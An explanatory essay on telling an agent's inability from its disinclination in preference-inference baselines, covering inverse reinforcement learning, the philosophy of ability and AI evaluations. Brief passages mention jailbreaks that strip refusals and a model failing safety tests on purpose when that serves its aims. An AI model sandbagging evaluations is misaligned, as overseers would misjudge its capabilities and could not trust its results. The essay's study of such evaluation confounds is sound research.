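# Inability or disinclination: how to treat an agent's own capability limits in baselines for inferring its preferences

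## What does it mean to ask whether an agent could not or would not?

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what an agent wants from what it does. Roboticists use it to teach machines by example, psychologists use it to study people and animals, and safety researchers now use it to judge AI systems. Things an agent never does are hard to interpret, because a lack of skill and a lack of interest can look the same to an observer.

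A simple example illustrates most of the difficulty. A program has to reach a goal square in a grid world, a board on which some squares are walls. Someone watches several hundred runs and notices that the program never enters a particular room.

A program might stay out of a room because the door is locked, because it cannot work the handle, or because it could walk in but does not care to. The room stays empty in all three cases, but changing the program's situation or abilities can reveal the difference. If the room contains something worth going in for, the first program will enter once the door is unlocked, and the second will enter once it learns to work the handle. The third will stay out whatever anyone does to the door.

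"Cannot work the handle" can describe many different inabilities. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that searches a 3D environment for a reward and does not find it. The agent may not understand that a hidden object still exists, it may have a short memory, or it may steer badly, and we cannot tell which from a single failure.

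There is no firm border between obstacles in the environment and limits in the agent's own abilities. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, into grids where a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the key lay elsewhere. The model fetched the key and got through the door in all 100 runs. The lock was hardly an obstacle for that model, but the same door would in effect be a wall to a program that cannot plan a detour.

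### The terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to its situation, such as a person, a crow, or a language model that types its moves. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, and the state space is the set of all possible states. In the simplest grids, the state is just the square the agent stands on, but if there is a key and a door, the state also has to record whether the agent holds the key. A region is a set of states that the agent doesn't visit, when somebody wants to explain why. Here, the region is the squares of the empty room. Reward is a number attached to states or actions that represents what the agent wants. In the usual models, the agent acts to collect a lot of reward, though perhaps not perfectly.

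A constraint is anything that makes a region unreachable for the agent, regardless of its preferences. Disinclination is a preference, weak or strong, against entering a region the agent could reach.

Not all writers draw the line there. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) count any infeasible or prohibited behaviour as a constraint. Their example is a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h. A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and its engine limits how fast it can accelerate. Treating the two limits alike does no harm when predicting where the car will go, but it matters a good deal when working out what the driver wants. The engine is a constraint in the sense used here. The speed limit mostly isn't, since the driver could break it but prefers not to,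 out of respect for the law or fear of a fine.

Capability is what the agent would reliably achieve if it fully directed its skill at the task. This definition follows *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, in which the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They use scare quotes because they do not want to assume that a language model tries anything. The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes. A program that outputs random words will sometimes output the right answer to an arithmetic problem, but this does not make it capable of arithmetic.

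Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes when he is distracted or the room is badly lit. He still has the ability. An observer sees his performance, not the competence behind it, so a failure does not by itself show that the competence is missing. Whether an agent "would not" do something is a question about its propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a subject can do and propensities as what it tends to do.

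### What an indifferent agent would do

Whether an empty room needs explaining depends on how often we would have expected the agent to enter it. That expectation comes from a null baseline, which is the behaviour predicted for an agent with no preference about the room.

The imagined agent is indifferent only to the room, so it still takes sensible routes to the goal square. If the room is a dead end in a far corner, the indifferent agent never enters it either, and several hundred runs without a visit are no evidence of anything. But if the shortest path to the goal runs through the room, the indifferent agent goes through it nearly every time, so the lack of visits needs an explanation.

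Scobee and Sastry built a baseline of this kind from real behaviour. They recorded people walking across an empty space and used the recordings to estimate what the walkers were trying to do, such as keeping the route short. They then predicted how people would cross the space with nothing in the way. When later walkers steered around a patch of floor, the difference between the predicted and actual routes revealed an obstacle there. Their procedure looks for the constraint that rules out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything that anyone actually did. This works well for obstacles, but it cannot distinguish a patch of floor that people can't cross from one they avoid because it is sticky, and it would report a strong enough dislike as a barrier.

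A baseline can also reveal a preference when the agent does visit the place in question. In another of their grids, Arghal and colleagues gave the language model two equally short paths to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. An agent with no interest in keys has no reason to favour either path, but the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. That might only reflect a habit such as going left, so the team also ran the model on the same grid without the key. The routes with and without the key overlapped only moderately, which suggests that the key itself influenced the model's choice of path. The control grid kept the model's skill the same on both sides of the comparison, which is harder to arrange for a region the agent never enters.

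### Which side the agent's limits go on

Any prediction of what an indifferent agent would do assumes some level of skill. Suppose the real program is bad with door handles. If the observer gives the imagined agent the same limit, it acts as a constraint on both agents. Neither gets through the door, so the baseline predicts an empty room. If the observer instead imagines an agent that can open every door, the baseline predicts many visits, and the program's clumsiness becomes part of the difference the observer has to explain.

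Both arrangements appear in published work. In their main tests, Arghal and colleagues compared the language model with an optimal policy, which always takes a shortest path. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. That shortfall combines the effects of the model's inability with those of any disinclination it might have, and Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect limited capability.

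They then used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to reconstruct a rough map of where the model placed the walls, the goal and itself. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this reconstructed one. The probe makes many mistakes, so the figure is uncertain. Still, a good share of the shortfall seems to have come from an inaccurate map, and an observer who attributed it to a lack of interest in the goal would have been wrong about that share.

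*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's capability limits in its baseline by comparing the model's performance with the best it could have achieved at its own level of capability. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from blocks whose heights it can measure only roughly. A model that measures badly will not build the tallest tower, but the comparison does not penalize it for this if it makes full use of the measuring skill it has. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) made the same choice earlier in robotics. It infers forbidden regions from the routes a demonstrator takes and accounts for the demonstrator's dynamics and control limits, so a route that the demonstrator could not physically have followed never counts as one it rejected.

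Neither placement is a mistake in itself. Comparing an agent with a perfect one measures how far it falls short but doesn't identify the cause, so the shortfall alone is not enough to infer a preference.

### The two errors

When the baseline is too skilled, the observer mistakes inability for dislike. The imagined agent can open every door handle and visits the room all the time, while the real agent never does, so the observer concludes that the real agent dislikes the room.

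*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives an everyday example. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because it is the only packet she notices. A robot assumes she also considered the cheaper, fuller packet next to it, and so concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

An evaluator who doesn't distinguish "could not" from "would not" gives a weak AI system credit for being careful. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents that operate smartphones on 700 moments where the next tap could do harm. In one, the user has asked for a song and the screen demands a paid subscription first. The safe action is to ask the user, and the harmful one is to pay. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant also avoids paying. AutoGLM 9B, one of the weaker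 agents, avoided the harmful action in 90.5% of cases but took the safe action in only 19.0%. In the other 71.5%, it avoided harm without doing anything useful.

Tang and colleagues also tested several models without screenshots on a subset of 200 cases. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Removing the screenshots made the agents look safer, but this kind of harmlessness may well disappear once an agent learns to read the screen.

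"Did nothing useful" is not a pure measure of inability, though. When the team reran the test with a prompt that gave the agents more freedom to act without asking, the rate went up for most of the models they tried, even though a prompt does not change what a model can do.

Safe behaviour in weak systems is not always due to incompetence, either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found that models with similar scores on exam-style tests of knowledge differed in safety. Among models from the same organisation, the link between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged near zero. Exam scores are, however, a poor guide to whether an agent can carry out practical steps such as finding the right button. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares a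 smaller and a larger model from the same family under pressure to hit performance targets. In some cases only the smaller model behaved safely, and in others only the larger one did. Harmlessness that depends on weakness is therefore unreliable, but greater skill does not always lead to harm.

The opposite error comes from a baseline with too little skill. The observer assumes that programs of this kind cannot open doors, so the imagined agent never enters the room. The real program can open the door but chooses not to, so it never enters either. Because the two behave the same way, the observer sees nothing for a preference to explain and mistakes the program's dislike for inability.

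*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes how disinclination could be mistaken for inability in persuasion tasks. An AI system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is likely to do worse on these tasks, and someone who looks only at the score would conclude that it is a poor persuader.

A judge who mistakes disinclination for inability can wrongly conclude that an agent lacks a dangerous skill. Harding and Sharadin point to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. A jailbreak removes the refusal without teaching the model anything, so the model must already have had the skill. A developer who had recorded the refusals as inability would have no second safeguard ready when the refusals failed. The error gets worse if a model fails on purpose, and Arghal and colleagues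 note that a system could fail a safety test when failing serves its aims.

How much harm a wrong baseline does depends on the case. Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot that inferred a person's preferences from their route across a grid with patches of lava, while mistaken about which routes the person could have chosen. Most of the time the mistake did no harm. Crediting the person with extra routes was harmless on average if the best route of all was among those actually open to them. The robot's inferences were worse when the best route was unavailable to the person, and by far the worst when the robot also overlooked routes that the person did have. With both errors present, the person's route could be the worst one on the robot's list, and the robot then wrongly concluded that the person preferred long routes through lava. These were small artificial grids with mostly random sets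 of routes, so the frequencies probably don't carry over to real situations, though the reversal might.

Giving the imagined agent more skill makes us less likely to mistake dislike for inability, but more likely to mistake inability for dislike. A competence-matched null addresses this by using a null baseline whose agent has the same measured capability as the agent under study, but it depends on that measurement being accurate. If a test brings out less skill than a model really has, the baseline will be too low and dislike will again be mistaken for inability.

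## Which of an agent's own limits count as constraints?

Anyone who builds a competence-matched null has to decide which of the agent's limits the imagined agent should share. A robot arm too short to reach a shelf is an easy case, because no change in what the robot wants will make the arm longer. A fear of heights, a dislike of hard work or a trained refusal is harder to classify.

Philosophers have long worked on a closely related problem, usually because they cared about free will or moral duty. Their examples carry over well to preference inference, but their reasons for counting some limits as constraints and not others sometimes don't.

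### Would it succeed if it tried?

The most familiar proposal is the conditional analysis of ability, which says that an agent can do something if and only if it would do it if it tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) traces the idea to David Hume, who defined liberty as a power to act or not act as the will decides. The analysis is attractive for preference inference because if an agent would succeed by trying and never does the thing, it presumably isn't trying, and the observer can then ask why.

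J. L. Austin raised a problem for the conditional analysis in 1956. Suppose a good golfer tries to hole an easy putt and misses. It is then false that she would have holed it if she had tried, so the analysis implies that she was unable to hole it, even though she holes putts like that nearly every time.

A defender can answer that the golfer who missed the putt lacked the specific ability on that occasion but kept the general ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a trained tennis player, who has the specific ability to serve when she is at the service line with a ball and a racquet, but only the general ability when she is miles from any court without a racquet. The distinction doesn't fit the putt well, because the golfer had her putter, her ball and a place to stand, which is as much as the tennis player has at the line. Romy Jaster's account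 fits the miss better. She holds that an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to, and one miss barely changes that proportion. Capability is an ability of this kind, since it concerns what an agent would reliably achieve.

A baseline should account for both an agent's general ability, meaning its skills, and its specific ability, meaning whether it can use those skills on a given occasion. Capability tests mostly measure general ability, but whether an agent could have entered a region it stayed out of depends on its specific ability at the time. For example, a tennis champion who spends a year on an oil rig serves no aces, but this doesn't show that she has lost interest in tennis. Her baseline needs to reflect whether she had a court and equipment each day, as well as how well she serves.

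Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample works in the other direction. He imagines being offered a bowl of candy that contains small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would succeed, since his arm works and the bowl is within reach. But he can't choose to, so he is unable to touch one even though the conditional is true. A severe phobia of spiders would make someone unable to touch a spider in the same way.

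Philosophers have tried to repair the analysis, with mixed results. Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues require that some "practically available" action would lead to the result if the agent tried it. Reaching for the red ball is presumably not available to Lehrer's man, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the proposal doesn't explain what makes an action available to one person and not another. Other philosophers treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, as a glass has a disposition to break when struck. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this view has some of the same problems. So the conditional analysis handles limits such as short arms and locked doors, but has trouble when something prevents the agent from trying.

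### Being unable to bring oneself to do it

Estlund (2011) focuses on those cases in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*. He argues that justice can demand things that people can't bring themselves to do. His working account of ability, which adds a few words to the conditional analysis, is that a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up.

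Estlund's main example is Bill, who dumps his household garbage by the side of the road. Bill is so selfish that he can't bring himself to deal with it properly, but he has no phobia or compulsion, and he would succeed if he tried and kept at it. Estlund concludes that Bill is able to do it, so "can't will" does not imply "can't do". He also argues from duty. If nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do, and Bill plainly has a duty not to dump his garbage, then he must be able to comply. Estlund sets aside addictions, phobias and compulsions, so Lehrer's candy example is not an objection to his view.

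Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, questions the words "not give up" in Estlund's account of ability. Danny starts a book, finds after a week that writing is hard, and never thinks of it again. Claudia works on a book for a year, until despair and lack of confidence stop her. She tries again two years later, and then several more times, with the same result. By Estlund's account both can write a book, because both fail only by giving up. Wiens disagrees about Claudia. He proposes that a person is able to do something if repeated good-faith attempts would tend to succeed. By this test Claudia can't write a book, and it remains open whether Danny can.

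Estlund (2015) responds in *Reply to Wiens* with two examples of people who give up after a serious effort but still seem able to do what they attempted. Tal leaves his law practice to write, works hard for months, and then reluctantly returns to law because he finds he wants it more than writing. Janna keeps her investments out of apartheid South Africa at great expense, believing that she must, but eventually gives in. If failing after a good-faith effort means being unable, then Janna was unable to keep her money out and had no duty to, which Estlund finds implausible.

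Wiens (2016), in *Rejoinder to Estlund*, replies that Tal changed his mind, whereas Claudia, when she reflects calmly, still judges that writing a book is the best thing she could do with her life. Wiens adds that Estlund infers Janna's ability from her duty, but one could equally reason from her ability to her duty. Wiens also points out that tending to succeed if one persists might be necessary for ability but not sufficient, since ability may also require the motivation to try.

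The dispute over Janna is mostly about duty, so someone who only wants to infer preferences can set it aside. The contrast between Tal and Claudia does matter. Tal has no finished book because he prefers the law, and an observer who infers this from his choice is right. The same inference about Claudia would be wrong, or at least too quick. Wiens notes that one could insist that quitting reveals her true preference, but this assumes that people always choose what they prefer, which is what is in doubt. So even if Estlund is right that Claudia is able to write a book, it doesn't follow that she doesn't want to.

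Harry Frankfurt described a different kind of inability, which he called volitional necessity, in his 1982 essay *The Importance of What We Care About*. His example was Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Luther was physically and mentally able to recant, but he could not bring himself to do it because he cared about something that made recanting unthinkable. An unwilling addict's will is also fixed, but unlike Luther, he wants to be rid of what fixes it.

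Frankfurt has another example that helps answer sceptics who take "I can do no other" to be just an emphatic way of saying "I won't". A mother decides after careful thought to give up her child for adoption, then discovers at the last moment that she can't go through with it. "Won't" doesn't describe her very well, because she had made up her mind to do it. Estlund could accept all of this and still call her able, since on his account she lacks only the will. Luther's case seems fairly easy to classify. His refusal expresses what he cares about most, and an observer who treated it as a constraint in the baseline would erase the preference they were looking for. The mother is closer to Claudia, because she can't bring herself to do what she has decided to do.

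### What "trying" means for a language model

It isn't clear that any of this applies to language models, because they may not have a will. Harding and Sharadin, whose definition of capability has been used so far, avoid the problem by replacing "tries to do the task" with "produces an output that is best explained by its being directed at the task". A model then has a capability if there is at least one set of background conditions in which its outputs reliably succeed whenever they are directed at the task. Background conditions include the prompt, the method of picking words from the model's probabilities, and any filters or other software around the model.

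Their test for whether an output is directed at a task is that the output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Suppose a model answers "57" when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and writing "plus" instead of "+" shouldn't. A model instructed to always say 57 gives the same correct answer, but it keeps saying 57 when the numbers change, so it wasn't trying to add. A model can also be trying to add, in this sense, and get the sum wrong.

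An evaluator then discards the outputs that fail the test and counts successes among the rest. If a model refuses nearly every request, few outputs remain, and Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing firm conclusions from them. They also admit that behaviour can never fully settle which explanation is best. A model that always returns the right sum plus one would pass both halves of the test, because its answers change with the numbers but not with the phrasing. It would look like a model that tries to add and can't, but it might equally be adding correctly and then spoiling the result.

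### Five cases

A program without a browser never posts anything on a website. It lacks the specific ability, like the tennis player without her racquet, and the limit is a constraint on every run without a browser. Harding and Sharadin would still credit the program with the general capability if it posts reliably once it has a browser. They argue similarly that if a perfect filter blocks every harmful output, the model and filter together can't produce one, but the model on its own keeps the capability. An observer who sees only the filtered output learns nothing about what the model is inclined to write. None of the accounts supports inferring a dislike from either absence.

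The accounts disagree about whether missing knowledge makes an agent unable to do something. Estlund says that he might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck on one try, but that he doesn't have the ability to. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, defines a group of agents as unable to bring about an outcome when none of its joint actions guarantees that outcome no matter what everyone else does. Applied strictly, this definition makes Estlund able to draw the jack. If the jack is the eleventh card, taking the eleventh card guarantees that he draws it, and nothing stops him from taking that card except that he doesn't know it's the right one. Wang leaves agents with imperfect information to later work.

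A baseline should follow Estlund's view here. Someone who badly wants the jack but can't see the faces will draw it about once in 52 attempts, as often as someone who doesn't care. If the imagined agent could see through the cards, the real one would appear to dislike jacks. The case is less clear when an agent could easily cure its ignorance. The shopper who missed the cheaper peanuts could perhaps have found them by looking at the shelf for longer. If so, her ignorance may partly reflect how little she cares about peanuts.

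The accounts disagree most openly about cases where success would take great effort. Neither Danny nor Claudia succeeds by simply trying, so the plain conditional analysis counts both as unable to write a book. Estlund counts both as able, and Wiens thinks only Danny might be. Under the definitions used here, effort is usually a cost and not a constraint, since an agent with a strong enough reason would make the effort. But then the agent's disinclination is toward the effort, and it may have nothing to do with what the effort would achieve.

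In a darker example from Wiens, Maggie lives under a dictator who kills dissidents and their families, and she wants to help organise a protest. Several times over the years she tries to tell her husband or her closest friend, but each time she is too afraid to speak. Wiens counts her as unable to speak out, while Estlund counts her as able unless the fear disrupts her breathing, voice or capacity to think. Neither would infer that she likes the dictator. To find out what she thinks of him, an observer should compare her with an imagined person who is indifferent to him but equally afraid. That person would also keep quiet, so Maggie's silence is no evidence either way.

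A trained refusal looks at first like disinclination. Developers commonly produce refusals with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that this changes how often the model tries to do a harmful task but mostly doesn't change what happens if it tries. They point out that the training makes few changes to the model compared with earlier training, and that a little further training undoes it. They regard the retrained system as strictly a new model, but if the retraining took little effort, they still count it as indirect evidence that the old model had the capability.

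Harding and Sharadin also consider a refusal that no prompt could get past. The conditional might still be true, since the model would perhaps succeed if it tried, but most people would say that it had lost the ability. The case has the same structure as Lehrer's candy, and they suggest the same repair, which is to require that the action be practically available. For a model that produces text, they propose measuring this by the probability of the outputs that would count as performing the action. On this measure, a refusal that gives way once in ten attempts and one that never gives way under any input lie on a single scale, with no obvious point where a strong disinclination becomes a constraint.

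The last case is a model that training has left with a habit of giving short answers. Someone asks it to assess a product and notices, over hundreds of replies, that it never mentions the drawbacks. If it describes them at length whenever a prompt asks for detail, it can mention them, so the habit is not a constraint. But it would be odd to call the habit a dislike of mentioning drawbacks, since it cuts off everything that tends to come late in an answer. The model has a general tendency towards brevity, so the sensible comparison is with an imagined model that is just as brief and has no preference about drawbacks. A baseline may therefore need to share some of an agent's habits and feelings, such as this brevity or Maggie's fear, although they aren't constraints.

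Brevity can also affect whether a model succeeds. Harding and Sharadin distinguish prompts that get a model to attempt the intended task from prompts that help it succeed once it does. Asking for step-by-step reasoning mainly does the second. A model that answers a hard sum in one word may be trying, in their sense, and have the capability, but fail because it hasn't written out its working. When nobody asks for the working, the model may be unable to get the correct answer, much as a tennis player without a racquet is unable to serve.

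### Raising the stakes

Disagreements like these make it useful to have a working criterion that doesn't depend on the meaning of "able". One candidate is to ask whether the agent would enter the region if it gained more by doing so, with its tools, knowledge and skill unchanged. If it would stay out however large the gain, the limit is a constraint. Otherwise the limit is a disinclination, and the smallest gain that would get the agent to enter roughly measures its strength.

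An agent that can reach the region enters when w × s is greater than c, where s is the size of the offer, w is how much the agent cares about each unit of it, and c is how strongly it objects to entering, in the same units as w × s. A constraint keeps the agent out for every value of s.

Estlund comes close to this criterion when he remarks that the right threats and incentives can often overcome what looks like a motivational incapacity. He later illustrates the idea and its limit with a very high ladder. Most people climb the lower rungs without much thought. They won't climb the next rungs without a good reason, but Estlund sees no basis for calling them unable to. Higher still, a person may be too afraid to think straight, and he allows that she may then have lost the ability to climb.

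The criterion starts to fail between the rungs that need a good reason and the rungs that nobody could manage in their right mind. Every real offer has a maximum, and if c is larger than anything the observer can offer, the agent stays out and the limit looks like a constraint. Luther would have seemed physically unable to recant. This is a serious defect in a tool for inferring preferences, because it misses the strongest ones. Some offers would also be wrong to make. Estlund notes that amputating the hands of thieves would be wrong even if it ended theft, and an observer can hardly threaten Maggie's children to find out whether she can speak.

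An agent may also be unmoved by the particular stakes on offer (w is close to zero). A hermit who turns down a large sum to leave his cave isn't necessarily trapped in it. The problem is worse for language models. A model told in its prompt that a correct answer will earn it a million dollars can't collect the money, and its training may or may not have left it with a tendency to work harder when told this. A lack of response to higher stakes in the region is therefore weak evidence of inability unless the experiment has shown that the agent responds to those stakes elsewhere.

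Higher stakes can also change what the agent is able to do. A large enough reward may lead it to buy the missing tool or learn the missing skill, which would make a real constraint seem to disappear. The criterion therefore holds tools, knowledge and skill fixed. Higher stakes can also make the agent perform worse. Harding and Sharadin borrow the example of a dancer who can dance but flails whenever she tries because trying makes her nervous. A bigger prize would presumably make her dance even worse.

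These failures weaken different conclusions. If an agent goes in after the offer rises, and its tools and skills stayed the same, then it could have gone in before. If it stays out, the observer learns much less, because the door may be locked, the aversion may be very strong, or the offer may be worthless to the agent. The door may also be locked and the agent unwilling to go in anyway, perhaps because it came to dislike a room it could never enter. An observer who correctly concludes from the higher offer that the agent can't go in would then miss that it also doesn't want to.

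When changing the stakes doesn't change what the agent does, Frankfurt's contrast between Luther and the addict suggests also asking whether the agent would remove the limit if it could. People with phobias often pay for treatment, and Claudia would presumably welcome more confidence. Luther would have refused a pill that made recanting easy. If the agent wants to be rid of a limit, that is a reason to treat it as a constraint, while wanting to keep it is a reason to treat it as part of what the agent prefers. This evidence is weaker for a language model, because the training that produced a refusal may also have shaped what the model says about wanting to keep it.

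## Can behaviour alone separate a weak ability from a weak preference?

Observers often can't raise the stakes or unlock a door, and have only a record of what the agent did. The usual way to infer preferences from such a record is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain a given policy or recordings of it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that collects a lot of a given reward. The inverse method requires an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Some versions assume that it always takes the best action, and others that it usually takes good actions but sometimes slips. Under either assumption, if a program always takes the long way round a room, the observer will infer that it dislikes going in, even if it goes round only because it can't work the door handle.

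### Any reward can explain any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without assuming anything about how well the agent plans. They split the explanation of a policy into two parts. The reward function R describes how much the agent values each action in each state. The planner p maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, habits and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assumed that the observer already knows the whole policy and environment, so any remaining ambiguity isn't due to a shortage of data.

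They prove (Theorem 1) that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner turns R into π. To see this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. So the program that never enters the room might love the room, hate it or not care about it, and in each case some planner produces the behaviour we saw.

Anyone who acts on the inferred reward risks high regret, which is the gap between the reward a policy gets and the most it could have got. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever policy a helpful robot follows, there is some reward that fits the observed behaviour and under which the robot's regret is at least half the worst possible.

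The obvious objection is that nobody would believe in a planner that ignores its reward. We normally dismiss contrived explanations by preferring simple ones, and one might expect this to work here too. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't, using three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy at all:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always returns π. The program wants nothing and simply does what it does.
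- The reward is 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The program is perfectly rational, and every step it takes around the room is exactly what it wants.
- The reward is −1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The program hates everything it does and is perfectly incompetent at avoiding it.

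They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. Applying the planner in a compatible pair to its reward gives π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. But each degenerate pair needs only a few more lines of code than π. The degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be, so favouring simpler explanations won't rule them out.

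A sensible account of a person's preferences and biases is probably longer than a degenerate one. People will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to specify both effects. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible accounts are always more complex than degenerate ones, and their arguments are informal. The arguments also depend on using a "reasonable" computer language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code.

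Another of their arguments doesn't need the conjecture. If we reverse both the true planner and the true reward, the agent has the opposite preferences and a planner that pursues the opposite of what it is given. The policy stays the same, and the description gets only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish an agent that avoids a room it dislikes from one that likes the room but always acts against that preference.

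People judge each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. Even the test of unlocking the door to see whether the program goes in depends on one. If it goes in, a sceptic can still say that it wanted to stay out and went in by mistake. To rule this out, we have to assume that agents don't systematically do the opposite of what they want, which seems a modest assumption.

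### Precise and mild, or clumsy and strong

The standard noisy-choice model makes an assumption of this kind. It says that an agent takes better actions more often, and that the rationality parameter β determines how much more often. For a program that chooses between entering a room and staying out,

P(enter) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)),

where Δ is the reward it loses by entering. When β is zero, the program ignores its reward and enters half the time. When β is very large, it almost always takes the better option. A program with Δ = 0 has nothing to lose and also enters half the time, whatever its β.

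β and Δ appear in the formula only as a product, so the entry rate can reveal βΔ but not either number separately. Suppose that βΔ = 5. The program might be precise with a mild dislike of the room (β = 10, Δ = 0.5), or it might be erratic with a dislike ten times as strong (β = 1, Δ = 5). Both versions enter in 0.67% of runs, and both have about a 51% chance of never entering in 100 runs. Recording more runs will measure the entry rate more accurately, but will never favour one version over the other.

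A mild preference in a precise agent is also hard to tell from a hard constraint. A locked-out program will always stay out for 100 runs, and a precise program with a mild dislike of entering will do so about half the time, so 100 empty runs are only about twice as likely if the door is locked. More runs help here, since after about 450 the program with the mild dislike would have only a 5% chance of never having entered. But if its dislike were twice as strong (still only Δ = 1), it would have about a 96% chance of staying out for 1,000 runs.

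Whether the confound is harmful depends on what the observer wants to know. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that assuming the wrong β in this model rescales the whole inferred reward but does not change the inferred ranking of policies. An observer with the wrong β can still correctly infer that the program would rather stay out, but not how strongly.

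Once an observer knows part of the reward, overestimating the program's skill can lead them to mistake its errors for dislike. Suppose that going through the room saves time worth 1 to the program. A very erratic program with β = 0.1 and no feelings about the room will go through it in 52.5% of runs. An observer who assumes that β = 5 expects an indifferent program to go through in 99.3% of runs. To explain the difference, they have to suppose that the program dislikes the room by 0.98, which almost cancels the value of the time saved.

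An observer can also make the opposite error with the same numbers. A precise program with β = 5 and a real dislike of 0.98 goes through the room in 52.5% of runs. An observer who assumes that β = 0.1 expects the same rate from an indifferent program, and so infers no dislike.

### Inferring a constraint from missing routes

Scobee and Sastry's maximum-likelihood method, which inferred an obstacle from the paths people walked, starts with a "nominal model", which combines a model of the environment without the unknown constraints and a reward, such as one for reaching the goal quickly. The nominal model can be generic or fitted to recordings from before anything changed. It gives each possible route a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the total reward along the route and β is the agent's precision. Scobee and Sastry drop β from their formulas and treat the size of the reward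 as accounting for it, so the observer has already assumed how precise the agent is before the inference starts.

The method next lists candidate constraints, each of which forbids one state, one kind of action, or one feature, such as a floor colour. For each candidate, it adds up the nominal probability of all the routes the candidate would rule out. It then discards any candidate that a recorded run violates and chooses the remaining one with the largest total.

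This choice makes the recorded runs as likely as possible. If a constraint rules out routes with total probability m, the remaining routes share that probability, and each recorded run becomes 1/(1 − m) times as likely. A constraint that rules out half of the expected behaviour makes a set of ten recorded runs about a thousand times as likely.

The method then adds the chosen constraint to the model and repeats the process until another constraint would barely improve the fit. The limit on the candidates and the stopping rule are both necessary, because without them the best-fitting model would forbid everything the agent was never seen to do.

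Scobee and Sastry tried this on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 recorded runs. The method found real constraints but missed others, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so agents almost never had a reason to make that move, and its absence from the runs was unsurprising. In the test with 16 walkers, the method also marked three squares outside the obstacle.

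Now suppose that the nominal model gives a program a 50% chance of entering a room in each run, and the program stays out in all 100 runs. A constraint on the room makes this record about 10<sup>30</sup> times as likely as the nominal model does. The ratio is this large because the method compares a constraint only with indifference. It leaves out a mild dislike in a precise program, which, as we saw, explains the record almost as well.

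The method also requires every recorded run to respect a constraint, so a single visit to the room rules the constraint out. For the program with βΔ = 5, there is about a 50% chance that 100 runs will include no visits, in which case the method will report that the room is forbidden; otherwise it will report that it isn't.

The result is a set of forbidden state-action combinations, with no indication of why they are forbidden. In the car example, the speed limit and the weak engine end up in the same set.

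The method makes a different kind of mistake when the nominal model is too skilled. Suppose a wheeled delivery robot can't climb stairs, and the only stairs in its building lead to an upper corridor that offers a short cut to the goal. A nominal model that can climb predicts frequent use of the short cut, so the method looks for a constraint to explain why the robot never takes it. Every route that uses the stairs also uses the corridor, so forbidding either would rule out the same routes. If the candidate constraints are individual places, the method can't distinguish between the two and may report that the corridor is off limits, even though the robot would have no difficulty there if someone carried it up. With a nominal model that can't climb, the method would predict no visits to the corridor and report no constraint, which is correct for this robot. But it would also report no constraint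 for a robot that could climb and avoided the corridor because it disliked it.

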